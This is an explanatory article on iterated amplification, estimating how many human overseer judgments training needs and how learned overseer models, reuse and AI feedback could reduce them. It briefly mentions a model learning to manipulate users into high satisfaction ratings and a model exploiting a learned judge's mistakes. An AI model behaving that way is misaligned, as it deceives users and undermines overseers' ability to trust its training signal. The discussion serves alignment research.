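# How many human judgments iterated amplification needs, and ways to need fewer

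## How iterated amplification uses human judgment

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks that are too big or complicated for a person to do alone, or even to grade. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the AI system in training. The system then learns to give those answers without the person, which makes it better at helping with harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the method in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* while working at OpenAI, and tested it on five small algorithmic puzzles, using a program in place of the person. They write H for the human, whom other writers call the overseer, and X for the model in training.

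H's time is the scarce resource. Developers can run as many copies of X as their hardware allows, but the training data ultimately depend on human decisions, which people make slowly.

### Tasks nobody can grade

A machine learning system improves by using a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. In Go, a program can produce the signal by counting the score. Other tasks need a person to provide it. For example, no simple program can tell whether a car is driving well, but a passenger can, and a model can learn from the passenger's ratings. For jobs like designing a city's transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, one person can't do the work or take in enough of the material to judge someone else's attempt.

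Developers could still get a training signal in other ways, but each has problems. They could train a model to imitate people's opinions of transit plans, but those opinions may be far from the best available. They could wait to see how the finished transit systems perform, but that would delay the data by ten years. Or they could choose an easy measure that usually accompanies a good result, such as users' reported satisfaction. But a model that optimizes hard for reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

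Iterated amplification requires less of the person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, lists two assumptions: a person can split a piece of the task into clear smaller parts, and can do very small instances of the task unaided. For example, someone who couldn't defend a whole network could still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. They could also tell whether one line of a log file is suspicious. Whether these assumptions hold for interesting tasks in general is mostly an open question. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody has evaluated on realistic tasks.

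### One question through the loop

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work through the example of a city that wants to know which of two designs for a public transit system is better. H gets this question, Q, and asks subquestions before answering it. The first, Q₁, might be how useful each design would be. A copy of X returns an answer, A₁. H reads it and picks a second subquestion, such as the total cost of each design, which a copy of X also answers. A third might be about risks. After k subquestions, where the developers fix k in advance, H reviews the answers and decides on a final answer, A. The transcript of this process is (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).

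X then trains on the pair (Q, A) alone, without the middle of the transcript. It learns to get from the question to the answer in one step, not necessarily the way H did. According to the 2018 paper, X may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which is a strength because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient.

X can answer "compare the usefulness of the two designs" because that question also comes up separately in training. When it does, H splits it into further subquestions about which routes or groups of riders each design serves badly, how many people will ride, and how common delays will be. Each transcript therefore goes only one level deep, and H never has to work through the whole decomposition of a question. But the training questions must then cover every subquestion H might ask, as well as the questions people care about.

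At the start, X answers at random, but H can answer some easy questions without it, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help on easy questions, H can do slightly better on harder ones. X then learns to copy those answers too, and the process repeats. At each point, H working with several copies of X does modestly better than X alone. X can learn from even a small improvement, such as ten copies working together doing 10% better than one. H also doesn't have to read everything. For a question about a hundred-page design document, H can read short passages and use subquestions to cover the rest.

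The two halves of this process are called amplification and distillation. In amplification, H answers with the help of several copies of X, and in distillation, X is trained to give this slower combination's answers directly. One of each makes a round. H is the same human in every round, and only X changes. The 2018 implementation ran both halves continuously, so a round there is more a way of thinking about the process than a distinct event. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares it to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its neural network suggests moves, a slow search through possible continuations uses the suggestions to find better moves, and the network is then trained to predict the search's choices.

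If X learned perfectly in every round, then after the first round it would answer as H does alone, and after the second it would answer as H does with helpers who are each as good as H alone. If the rounds continued forever, the result would be HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", a tree in which a human consults copies of the same human, who consult further copies. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, treats HCH as the limit of the version of amplification in which X learns by imitation, and notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is therefore an idealization that the trained system is supposed to approximate.

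The tree also gives some idea of how much human work distillation avoids. According to a reader's comment under *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, if H consults two copies of the model each time and the first model is useless, the model after n rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people. That is 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. H fills only the top position in the tree, and X fills all the positions below.

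### Why a person stays in the loop

Christiano and colleagues keep H even after X is competent because "there is no external objective to guide learning". AlphaGo Zero needed no human advice on which moves were good because the rules of Go determine who won. No such rule exists for the transit question, so what counts as a good answer is only implicit in how H splits questions and combines the answers.

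The paper's appendix gives an example in which one design is cheaper to build and the other is cheaper to maintain. To trade these off, H might ask about interest rates on the city's debt, returns on other uses of the money, and how much the people of the city care about costs now against costs later. X could in principle look up the first two, but how much people ought to care about later costs is a value judgment that somebody has to make. If H never asks about delays, nothing in X's training leads it to learn that delays matter. According to the paper, if there were an external measure of quality, no human would need to propose how to split the question, and an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best.

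Much of the safety case for the method rests on the same fact. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) restates that the stronger AI's capabilities and behavior are all supposed to come from human supervision. This depends on distillation adding nothing of its own, which *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* lists as a condition the method must meet but does not claim that any known technique meets.

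The argument shows that the goal has to come from H, but not that H has to make every decision in person. Hubinger says in a footnote that the model can take H's place some fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident, and that the result is "effectively the same". He offers no measurements to support this, but it seems likely to hold if the model predicts H well. The 2018 experiments already used a second model, H', to predict H's decisions, and the paper describing them suggests that a sophisticated enough X might eventually choose subquestions itself.

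Some decisions also seem to define more of the goal than others. Finding comparable transit projects and estimating their costs looks like factual work that H could delegate early, unlike deciding what risk of a breakdown is acceptable. But combining subanswers usually involves both facts and values, so no one can simply separate H's factual decisions from the rest and delegate them.

### RLHF and the units of human judgment

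The natural comparison for how much human judgment a method needs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. In RLHF, people compare two outputs and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from these choices to score outputs. If two outputs have scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce outputs that score highly, and the reward model can grade millions of outputs that no person has seen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots, with people giving feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022)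 applied it to the language model GPT-3, after a first stage in which people wrote good responses for the model to copy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

RLHF and iterated amplification both use human judgments, but the numbers of labels they need are hard to compare because people use the word "label" for at least five different kinds of work.

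| Unit | What the person does | In the transit example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Makes one choice inside the amplification loop | Picks "compare the total cost" as the next subquestion |
| Transcript | Makes all the choices for one question | Asks three subquestions, then gives the final answer: four decisions |
| Demonstration | Does the task, for a model to copy | Writes a full assessment of the two designs |
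| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs | Reads two assessments and chooses one |
| Step-level rating | Marks one step of a longer output | Marks one line of a cost estimate as right, wrong or unclear |

These can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate, and even within one row the count depends on what is treated as a single judgment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people check a model's solutions to mathematics problems line by line. They released 800,000 step-level labels covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, or about eleven labels per solution. The supervision covers each solution only up to its first mistake, and finding that mistake takes roughly the same work as deciding whether the solution is correct, so the dataset could also fairly be counted as 75,000 judgments.

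Rankings also inflate the count of judgments. Ouyang and colleagues asked each labeler to rank between four and nine outputs. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36. These comparisons overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they instead treated all the comparisons from one prompt as a single training item.

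The human time a method needs depends on how long each judgment takes as well as on the number of judgments. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work had, but used less than ten times as much human time. The increase in time was smaller because their labelers compared clips one or two seconds long, while the earlier studies had shown whole runs. An average answer took three to five seconds.

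At four seconds each, 10,000 comparisons of this kind take about eleven hours. If a transcript for the transit question took H one hour, which seems optimistic, 10,000 transcripts would take five years of full-time work. A comparison also usually provides only a single binary fact. Lambert notes that even when labelers grade their preference on an eight-point scale, developers commonly keep only which option they preferred. A one-sentence subquestion from H can give a model much more information, though it presumably takes longer to produce.

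A budget for iterated amplification has to state which unit it counts and how long each one takes before anyone can say whether the method is practical. Hubinger makes this one of his four tests for any proposal of this kind, asking whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method without losing that lead. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* leaves open how much training would cost. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) offers some theoretical encouragement. It describes formal protocols in which human judgments define what is correct, but a checking algorithm needs only a few of them to catch a wrong claim. In practice, whether the method is practical depends on how often training has to ask H and what can stand in for H the rest of the time.

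## Counting the human judgments in a training round

Answering a question by amplification takes the most human labor when you skip the training and put a person in every position of the HCH tree. Suppose each person asks b subquestions and the tree goes d levels below the top. The levels then have 1, b, b², …, bᵈ people, for a total of (bᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(b − 1). With five subquestions each and six levels below the top, that is 19,531 people.

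Each person gives one answer, and somebody has to choose a question for each person except the one at the top. That makes 39,061 decisions. At one minute per decision, answering a single top-level question takes about 650 hours, or roughly four months of full-time work.

In iterated amplification, H fills only the top position and makes k + 1 decisions per question: k choices of subquestion and one final answer. With k = 5, H makes six decisions, which take six minutes.

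The gap widens as the tree gets deeper, because the tree grows exponentially with depth while H's work grows linearly. If every round goes perfectly, X after R rounds answers like a tree with R − 1 levels below the top, so matching the six-level tree takes seven rounds. An eighth round would let X match a tree of 97,656 people and would take H no more work than any other round.

H's six minutes don't produce a trained system, though. They produce one training example, and X needs a great many of those.

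### The naive total

If H personally handles N questions in each of R rounds, H makes N(k + 1)R decisions in total. Multiplying this by the average time per decision gives the hours H spends.

Suppose one round uses ten million questions, each with three subquestions as in the transit example, and each decision takes H one minute. H then makes 40 million decisions, which take about 667,000 hours, or 333 years at 2,000 working hours a year. Seven such rounds would take more than 2,300 years.

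Nobody measured these inputs on a real task, but they aren't unreasonably high. Christiano and colleagues report that ordinary supervised learning, in which a model copies correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples to learn their five puzzles. They say this number would be prohibitive if an outside expert had to supply the examples. Their system calls the overseer's stand-in 3 to 10 times per question. For ten million questions, that is 30 to 100 million decisions, or 500,000 to 1.7 million hours at one minute per decision.

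N is the number of distinct questions, not training steps. The same experiments used each question-and-answer pair about ten times before discarding it, so ten million questions would provide about a hundred million uses. Without this reuse, training would need about ten times as many human judgments.

For comparison, ten million RLHF comparisons at four seconds each take about 11,000 hours, a sixtieth of the time in the example. RLHF takes a quarter as many decisions, because it needs one per item where H makes four. Each decision is also fifteen times faster, so in this example how long H thinks matters more than how many subquestions H asks. But few people could choose a useful question about a transit budget in four seconds.

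A large AI developer could pay for 667,000 hours, which would cost $20 million at $30 an hour. But H would then be several hundred people working for a year. H's decisions define X's goal, and each person would make them differently, so X would learn some mixture of their habits. Written instructions could reduce the differences, but the instructions would then become a large part of the overseer.

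### Where the decisions go

One of the 2018 puzzles shows why k is rarely as small as it could be. The task is to find the distance from point x to point y in a network of one-way links. H, here a program, first asks whether x links directly to y, and answers "1" if it does. Otherwise H asks for the first point on the path, z, and checks that x links to z. It then asks for the distance from z to y and answers with that distance plus one. This takes five decisions, and two of the four subquestions are checks.

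Finding z is a separate question and takes more work. H asks X for a first step, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or picking a random neighbor of x. H checks that x links to both candidates and, if so, asks for the distance from each and keeps the closer one. This can take six subquestions and a final answer, for a total of seven decisions.

H needs the checks because X is still learning and often wrong. When the subanswers contradict each other or don't lead to an answer, H returns a question mark. Christiano and colleagues left these cases out when they measured whether X had mastered a level of difficulty, since predicting a question mark is easy and shows no skill at the task. These failures take almost no time when H is a program, but a person would spend several minutes on each one. They would also be most common early in training, so it would make sense to start a human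 H on questions that need no help from X.

### Why real tasks would cost more

The paper warns that realistic tasks will need many more human decisions than the puzzles did. Each term in the formula could grow.

N grows because the training questions must cover whatever H might ask. For the puzzles, the researchers could arrange this coverage by hand. One puzzle involves applying a fixed shuffle of 64 items up to 63 times. H answers a question about 40 applications by asking two questions about 20, and answers each of those by asking two about 10. If the researchers had drawn the number of applications evenly from 2 to 63, only about 3% of the questions would have involved two or three applications, although every longer calculation depends on those. They instead drew a fifth of the questions from each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63.

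Nobody can list the subquestions of transit planning in this way. The outline in the paper's appendix contains 28 questions, including the one at the top, and leaves the branch on risks unexpanded. Each question would need many variants, for other cities and other designs, before X could answer it reliably. According to the paper, developers in a realistic project would start from the questions people care about and have to construct the wider set themselves. Their choice of questions also affects what X is good at, because more of X's capacity goes to the kinds of question it is trained on most.

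k grows when a question contains a list. One item in the appendix asks H to identify the routes and groups of riders that a design serves well or badly and then, "for each", to assess how well the design meets their most important needs. A city may have 64 bus routes. H could ask about all of them in turn, or split the list into parts and let copies of X split those further, which keeps k small but makes the tree deeper and so takes more rounds. The table shows the tradeoff, assuming perfect learning and the same N in every round.

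| Subquestions per question (k) | Levels needed to reach 64 routes | Rounds (R) | Decisions per training question over all rounds, (k + 1)R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 27 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 130 |

The total number of human judgments hardly changes between two and eight subquestions, but asking about every route separately takes five or six times as many. A long list therefore needs a manageable number of judgments as long as H can split it. Some lists can't be split cleanly, for example when the value of one route depends on which others the city builds.

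R also grows when X makes mistakes. Suppose X answers 95% of subquestions correctly and H needs three correct subanswers. If the mistakes are independent, H gets all three only 86% of the time. X then learns from the flawed answers that result, which carries the errors into the next level. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this: the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was at the level below. Developers can respond with more checks, training questions or rounds, all of which take human time.

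In 2018, the paper's example of why realistic tasks need more data was that predicting H's decisions might require a high-quality language model. Developers now have such models before amplification begins, so X would start with general knowledge, such as what a bus route is, instead of answering at random. This should reduce N by a lot, though how much depends on the task. It doesn't shorten the time a person needs for a hard judgment.

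### Which term each saving would reduce

The naive formula assumes that a person makes every decision. If a person makes only a share p of them, and each takes time t, the total human time is N(k + 1)R × p × t. The main proposals for saving human effort reduce different parts of this product.

| Proposed saving | Term it reduces | How |
|---|---|---|
| A learned model of the overseer (H') | p | H' makes most decisions, and H makes enough to train it |
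| Learning from rare evaluations | p | H judges a small share of X's attempts |
| Reusing answers to subquestions | N | H answers a recurring question once |
| Choosing which questions to ask | N | H sees only the questions expected to teach X the most |
| AI feedback | p, and sometimes t | An AI gives the judgment, or drafts one for H to check |
| Weaker AI overseers | p | A less capable model takes H's place for some of the training |

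With a learned overseer model, H', H's work would depend on how many decisions H' needs to see, so X could train on ten million questions or a hundred million for the same human effort. In the 2018 experiments, H' needed thousands or tens of thousands of decisions per puzzle. H's work would still depend partly on R, because H' has to predict how H will react to X's subanswers. Those change as X improves, so H' needs fresh decisions from H throughout training.

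None of the methods in the table is meant to reduce k. The obvious way to reduce it is to let X choose the subquestions and have H give only the final answer. In the example, that would cut the number of decisions from 40 million to 10 million. But H's choice of subquestions is part of what defines a good answer, so letting X choose them would remove some of H's influence over that definition.

The savings also overlap, so developers can't simply multiply them. Suppose half of all questions are repeats, and a selection method sends only a tenth of questions to H. A good selection method would already skip most repeats, because X learns little from H's answer to a repeat. Removing repeats as well would therefore still leave H with close to 10% of the questions, rather than the 5% calculated by multiplying.

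### How rare human judgments have to be

Christiano's rule of thumb is that a project can afford to have H judge a fraction of attempts roughly equal to c/s, where c is the cost of running the model for one attempt at a task and s is the cost of supervising that attempt. If H judges a fraction f of attempts, the average attempt costs c + fs. When f = c/s, supervision costs as much as running the model, which doubles the total cost.

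He gave the example of an overseer ten times as expensive as the policy, the model that chooses the actions. The developers should consult this overseer on fewer than one attempt in ten. Consulting it every time would make training eleven times as expensive as running the policy alone, while doing so on one attempt in a hundred would add 10%.

The 2018 experiments were close to this break-even point, although in computing time and with no person involved. The system had to call both X and H' several times to produce one training pair, but it trained on each pair about ten times. Producing a pair therefore took about as long as training on it, and the total computation per question roughly doubled. The researchers generated the pairs in parallel on a separate machine, so the elapsed training time did not increase.

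Break-even is much harder to reach with a human overseer. Suppose H costs $60 an hour and an attempt by X costs one cent. The four decisions for one question take H four minutes and cost $4, as much as 400 attempts by X, so to break even H can handle only one question in 400. Out of ten million questions, H would handle 25,000, which takes 100,000 decisions and about 1,700 hours. One person could do this in ten months. H's time would cost $100,000, the same as running X on all ten million questions.

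The rule gets stricter as computing gets cheaper. If an attempt by X costs a tenth of a cent, H can handle only one question in 4,000. If an AI agent spends $4 of computing on each attempt, a human could spend four minutes on every one, though that may be too little if the attempt produced several hours' worth of work to judge.

A developer may also accept a worse ratio. Christiano remarked that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. He thought a method that only imitated the overseer would fall behind, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Reinforcement learning also requires more supervision, because the model tries many answers to the same question and somebody or something has to score each one. X didn't need this scoring on the puzzles because it learned by copying answers, but Christiano and colleagues expect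 many important applications to use a learned reward.

### Whether so few judgments would be enough

The break-even rule gives the number of judgments a developer can pay for. X may need more than that to learn the task, and people who have studied the method disagree about how likely this is.

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Ajeya Cotra was confident that the finished system should be about as cheap to run as any other learned model, because only its training procedure is unusual. She left the cost of training open because she had not explored what would have to be true for training to be practical.

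Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*, he called direct supervision, in which the overseer scores every action the model takes, very time-inefficient. But he thought it the most likely way forward if combined with semi-supervised techniques, which let a model learn from a few scored attempts and many unscored ones. In a separate discussion, he guessed that Christiano would consider iterated amplification plausibly competitive with reinforcement learning on a fixed reward if semi-supervised reinforcement learning worked well, since the added human effort could be a small fraction of the total cost.

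Shah also explained why developers shouldn't spend the whole budget on ordinary demonstrations. He said that a model that can learn from an amplified team could also learn the same skill by watching one unaided person for long enough, but that it would be much more efficient to alternate between improving the data and training on more of it. For example, no one could supply 10,000 examples of people proving theorems as hard as Fermat's Last Theorem. But a person could supply 10,000 examples of splitting a problem into parts that the current model can handle, and could do so again after the model improved.

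A reader of Christiano's proposals asked him whether training with such rare rewards would match standard reinforcement learning. When a reward takes little compute, a model can build an accurate internal picture of it and search through many actions for one that scores well. If the overseer cost ten times as much to run as the model, the reader expected the internal picture to be rougher and slower to use, so the model would test fewer candidates and choose worse ones. This would hurt performance even if the human labels were free, so the break-even rule leaves it out.

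A more basic doubt, raised in a comment on the same proposals, is that a few evaluations may not contain enough information to determine what the overseer wants. If each of the 25,000 affordable judgments were a choice between two options, together they would carry at most 25,000 bits, or about three kilobytes, roughly a page of text. That seems far too little to describe everything a city wants from its transit system.

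A small number of judgments might still be enough to point a model toward something it has already learned. The Atari and robot experiments of 2017 used feedback on less than 1% of the system's behavior, though for much simpler goals. A language model trained on thousands of arguments about transit has already learned something about what people want from it, so H's judgments would mainly have to show which of those people to agree with. Shah noted that it would be very hard to predict how iterated amplification would compare if developers came to train AI in some completely different way, and gave the language model GPT-2 as an example. Most leading systems now begin as language models, so neither his cautious optimism about reinforcement learning nor the doubts carry over directly.

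## Training a model to predict the overseer's decisions

In the 2018 experiments, a second model, H', made almost all of the decisions that would otherwise have fallen to H. H answered only enough questions to show H' what to do. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer that H chooses.
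2. H' trains on these records to predict what H will decide next.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains on the answers that H' and X produced together.

In the transit example, H' would choose each subquestion and the final answer in H's place. X would then train on the question and that answer, although H might never have seen either.

H' takes as input only the question and the subquestions and answers so far, never the whole of the underlying material, such as the full design documents. Christiano and colleagues expected H' to need much less data than X because H' only has to pick subquestions and combine the answers.

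### Why H' has to keep learning

H' has to keep training as X changes, because H's decisions depend on X's answers. In the shortest-path puzzle, X's answers early in training are mostly guesses, so H's checks usually fail and H returns a question mark. If H' trained only on these early records, it would learn to return question marks and would see few examples of what H does when the checks succeed.

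The same thing would happen with a human overseer. A person might ask for two separate cost estimates while X is unreliable, and stop doing so once X gets good at them.

Christiano and colleagues also used a running average of X over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, instead of the newest version, to answer the subquestions from H', so that the answers would change more gradually. Early experiments suggested that this made training more stable, and it didn't noticeably slow learning.

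### The five puzzles

The researchers tested the system on five puzzles and counted how often it consulted H, the hand-written program that stood in for a person.

| Puzzle | What X learns to answer | How H splits the question | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many applications of the same shuffle | Asks about half as many applications, twice | 7,000 |
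| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of earlier variables | Looks up the definition, then asks for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to a group of linked points | Asks for a point on the way to the labeled one, then for the label from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | Asks for the first point on the path, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |
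| Wildcard search | The sum of all table entries that match a pattern | Splits the pattern into two narrower ones and adds the results | 10,000 |

X learned to solve all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, while H' needed at most 24,000 queries to H.

A query here is probably one decision, since the paper elsewhere counts each decision by H' as a separate call. A permutation question takes three or four decisions, so 7,000 queries would cover about 2,000 questions. At one minute per decision, even the shortest-path puzzle would take a person only 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. One person could then serve as H throughout training, instead of several hundred people.

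H' made far more decisions than H. Each training run had between 100,000 and 200,000 batches, and each batch had 50 instances of a puzzle with, by the end, 64 or 128 questions about each. X used each answer about ten times, so H' and X still had to produce tens of millions of answers, each requiring three or more decisions. H made fewer than one in a thousand of these decisions, well below the break-even rate of one in 400 in the earlier example.

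### Why splitting a question is easier to learn than answering it

Wildcard search shows the difference most clearly. Each instance has a table that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to each of the 64 strings of six binary digits. A question gives a pattern such as `0**1**`, in which a star matches either digit, and the answer is the sum of the values of all matching strings. This pattern has four stars, so it matches 16 strings. X has to find and add up 16 table entries to answer in one step.

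H never needs the table. H replaces the first star with a 0 and asks X for the sum over `00*1**`, which matches eight strings. Suppose X returns 3. H then replaces the same star with a 1, asks for the sum over `01*1**`, and gets −1. H adds the two and returns 2. When only one star is left, H's subquestions are about single entries, and the system answers them by looking up the correct values.

H' has to learn to fill in the first star both ways and to add two small numbers. There are only 665 patterns with at least one star, so 10,000 queries could cover every pattern several times. X's task is much harder because it must give the right sum for any of more than 10³⁰ possible tables.

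The other query counts fit this explanation. Shortest path and union find needed the most queries, and H follows its most complicated procedures on those two. On shortest path, H also makes one of its choices at random. H' can't predict that choice, so it has to learn that both options are possible, which presumably takes more examples than learning a fixed rule.

If the number of queries depends on how complicated H's procedure is, real tasks will need many more queries. For example, if a transit question needed a hundred times as many decisions as shortest path, H would have to make 2.4 million decisions, which would take 20 years of full-time work at one minute each.

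### Whether the saving carries over to real tasks

Christiano and colleagues expected much higher counts on realistic tasks, but thought that splitting tasks would still be much easier to learn than solving them. They reasoned that splitting a task with X's help is "strictly easier" than solving it without X. Anyone who can solve a task alone can also do H's job by ignoring X and giving the answer, so H's job can't be harder.

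This is right about how hard the two jobs are to do. But H' has to predict how a particular person does the job, which can be hard even when the job is easy. It's easy to think of a useful next subquestion about a transit system, but there may be fifty useful ones, and H's choice among them could depend on a news story H read that morning. H' doesn't always need to match H exactly, since many of the fifty would lead to the same final answer. It does need to match H on the choices that affect what counts as a good answer, and the records don't show which choices those are.

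The argument also doesn't show that splitting a question is easier to learn than predicting its answer directly when correct answers are plentiful. With enough measurements of molecules, a model could learn to predict some chemical property directly. A physicist would split the question into steps of quantum mechanics, and those steps might be harder for X to learn than the property itself. This matters less for iterated amplification, which is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers.

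The puzzles also made H unusually easy to predict, because H was a program that followed the same procedure every time. OpenAI said in its 2018 announcement that using an actual person "introduces complications", and that it planned to do so but had not yet. People get tired, change their minds and split the same question differently on different days, so H' would need more examples to learn to predict their decisions.

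Each puzzle also splits into smaller versions of itself, and the researchers trained a fresh model for each puzzle, as Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019) pointed out in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. A rule that H' learned for patterns with two stars therefore worked for patterns with six. A transit question splits into different kinds of questions, such as ridership forecasts, construction costs and interest rates. Each kind splits in its own way, and H' would need examples of each.

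Finally, the system gave H true answers to the smallest questions. Some of the smallest transit questions, such as how much delay riders should have to put up with, have no answer to look up, so X would have to learn H's opinion.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged most of this. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn the messy ways people do it. The experiments do show that the training loop works when H' is good, and that a few thousand decisions can be enough to make H' good when H's procedure is simple.

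### What happens when H' is wrong

X never trains on H's own answers in this system. When H' predicts H badly, X learns to do what H' would do.

Suppose H asks about wheelchair access in one transit question out of fifty. It is rarely the most likely next subquestion, so an H' that always picks the most likely one may never ask it. X would then train on millions of answers that leave out wheelchair access. Random mistakes should do less harm than a consistent one like this, because they average out over many examples and X can still learn the usual answer.

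A small error rate can also produce several mistakes in a large tree. In a tree where each person asks three subquestions and there are five levels below the top, 364 people make 727 decisions. If H' predicts 99% of them correctly, it gets about seven wrong. Most of these mistakes might be harmless, such as requesting an unnecessary second cost estimate, but one could be in the decision about how to weigh cost against safety.

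The records make this worse because they only cover situations that H's own choices lead to. If H' asks one strange subquestion, it may end up in a situation that H would never have reached, with no examples of what to do next. Developers could fill this gap by having H take over partway through some of the attempts by H', but that would take more of H's time.

Developers might not notice these problems from X's scores. The 2018 system moved on to harder puzzles whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. Those answers came from H' and X, so X could pass by agreeing with a mistaken H'. The researchers could also compare X with the true answers, which they knew how to compute. Nobody can compute the true answer to the transit question, so developers would have to keep some of H's decisions out of training and test H' on them. If H' had a 1% error rate, a test on a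 thousand decisions would reveal about ten mistakes. Developers could estimate the overall error rate from those, but they would learn little about how H' does on rare subjects such as wheelchair access.

In this setup, X only copies the mistakes of H'. If developers instead used reinforcement learning to train X to score well with a learned judge, X could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studies this problem in RLHF.

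### Proposals for a test with people

The obvious next experiment was to replace the program with people. Stuhlmüller worked at Ought, a research organization running early amplification experiments with people in place of models. The 2019 document he wrote with Evans and Saunders outlines three projects, which cover high-school mathematics, imitating the internal steps of computer programs, and deciding how much computation to use on each question.

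In the mathematics project, a model might have to find the derivative of f(x) = x·g(x) + 3x³ at x = 1, where g(y) = y − 2. One way to split this problem is to write f as the polynomial 3x³ + x² − 2x, differentiate it to get 9x² + 2x − 2, and evaluate that at x = 1 to get 9.

Evans and colleagues considered two sources for such splits, human experts and a hand-written algorithm. Human data would work for more subjects, but they thought people's usual way of solving problems was unlikely to produce the most useful splits. Researchers would first have to find out which kinds help and then train experts to produce them, which would add to the human effort behind every decision. They recommended starting with an algorithm and moving to human experts later. They weren't working on any of the projects at the time, and the document has no results and no estimate of how many human decisions the projects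 would need.

### What later work with language models found

*Divide-or-Conquer?* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether splitting questions is easier to learn than solving them. GPT-3.5 broke questions into at most three subquestions, and a smaller model, Vicuna-13B, learned to produce the same subquestions. In a separate test, Vicuna learned to imitate how GPT-3.5 answered the subquestions. The scores, out of 100, are for mathematics problems (GSM8K), questions about passages of text (DROP), and questions made by joining two simpler ones (Bamboogle).

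| Model that splits | Model that solves | GSM8K | DROP | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 54.4 |
| Vicuna, after training | GPT-3.5 | 67.0 | 55.2 | 52.0 |
| Vicuna, before training | GPT-3.5 | 62.9 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Vicuna, after training | 49.0 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

Vicuna became about as good as GPT-3.5 at splitting, but stayed much worse at solving. This supports the 2018 claim using questions in ordinary language. However, Vicuna was already nearly as good as GPT-3.5 at splitting the mathematics problems before training, so it had little to learn there. It also wrote all its subquestions before seeing any answers, so it never had to react to a changing X as H' does.

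The experiment gives a rough idea of how much a person would have to write. The mathematics training set had about 7,500 problems, so a person doing GPT-3.5's job would have written at most 22,500 subquestions, close to the 24,000 queries for the shortest-path puzzle. Wu and colleagues suspected that a few demonstrations might be enough, because splitting a problem depends more on general logic than on knowledge.

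Most work since then has used no human examples. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained a small model to break up long inputs and pass the pieces to other model calls. The researchers collected 2,250 attempts by a much larger model, removed failures and attempts that ended after one step, and trained on the remaining attempts, about a thousand. *D-CORE* (2026) also does without the larger model and trains a model on its own ways of splitting tasks. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its splitting model by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, citing the cost of annotation as the reason.

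Some of this work suggests that H could concentrate on small problems. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to split short tasks, and the model could then handle tasks 2 to 64 times longer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, looked more closely at why this happens by training two models on the same worked solutions to arithmetic expressions. One model saw only its current subproblem, much as H' does, and the other saw the whole solution so far. On problems like those in training, the first model learned from somewhat fewer examples, but the second caught up. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times as long as any in training, the first got 99.6% right and the second 14.2%. So if H' learned from H's decisions on small questions, it might need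 few new ones for large questions of the same kind.

These training methods mostly rely on a way to score the final result, which the transit question lacks. With a mathematics problem, for example, a model can try many ways to split the problem and keep the ones that lead to the right answer.

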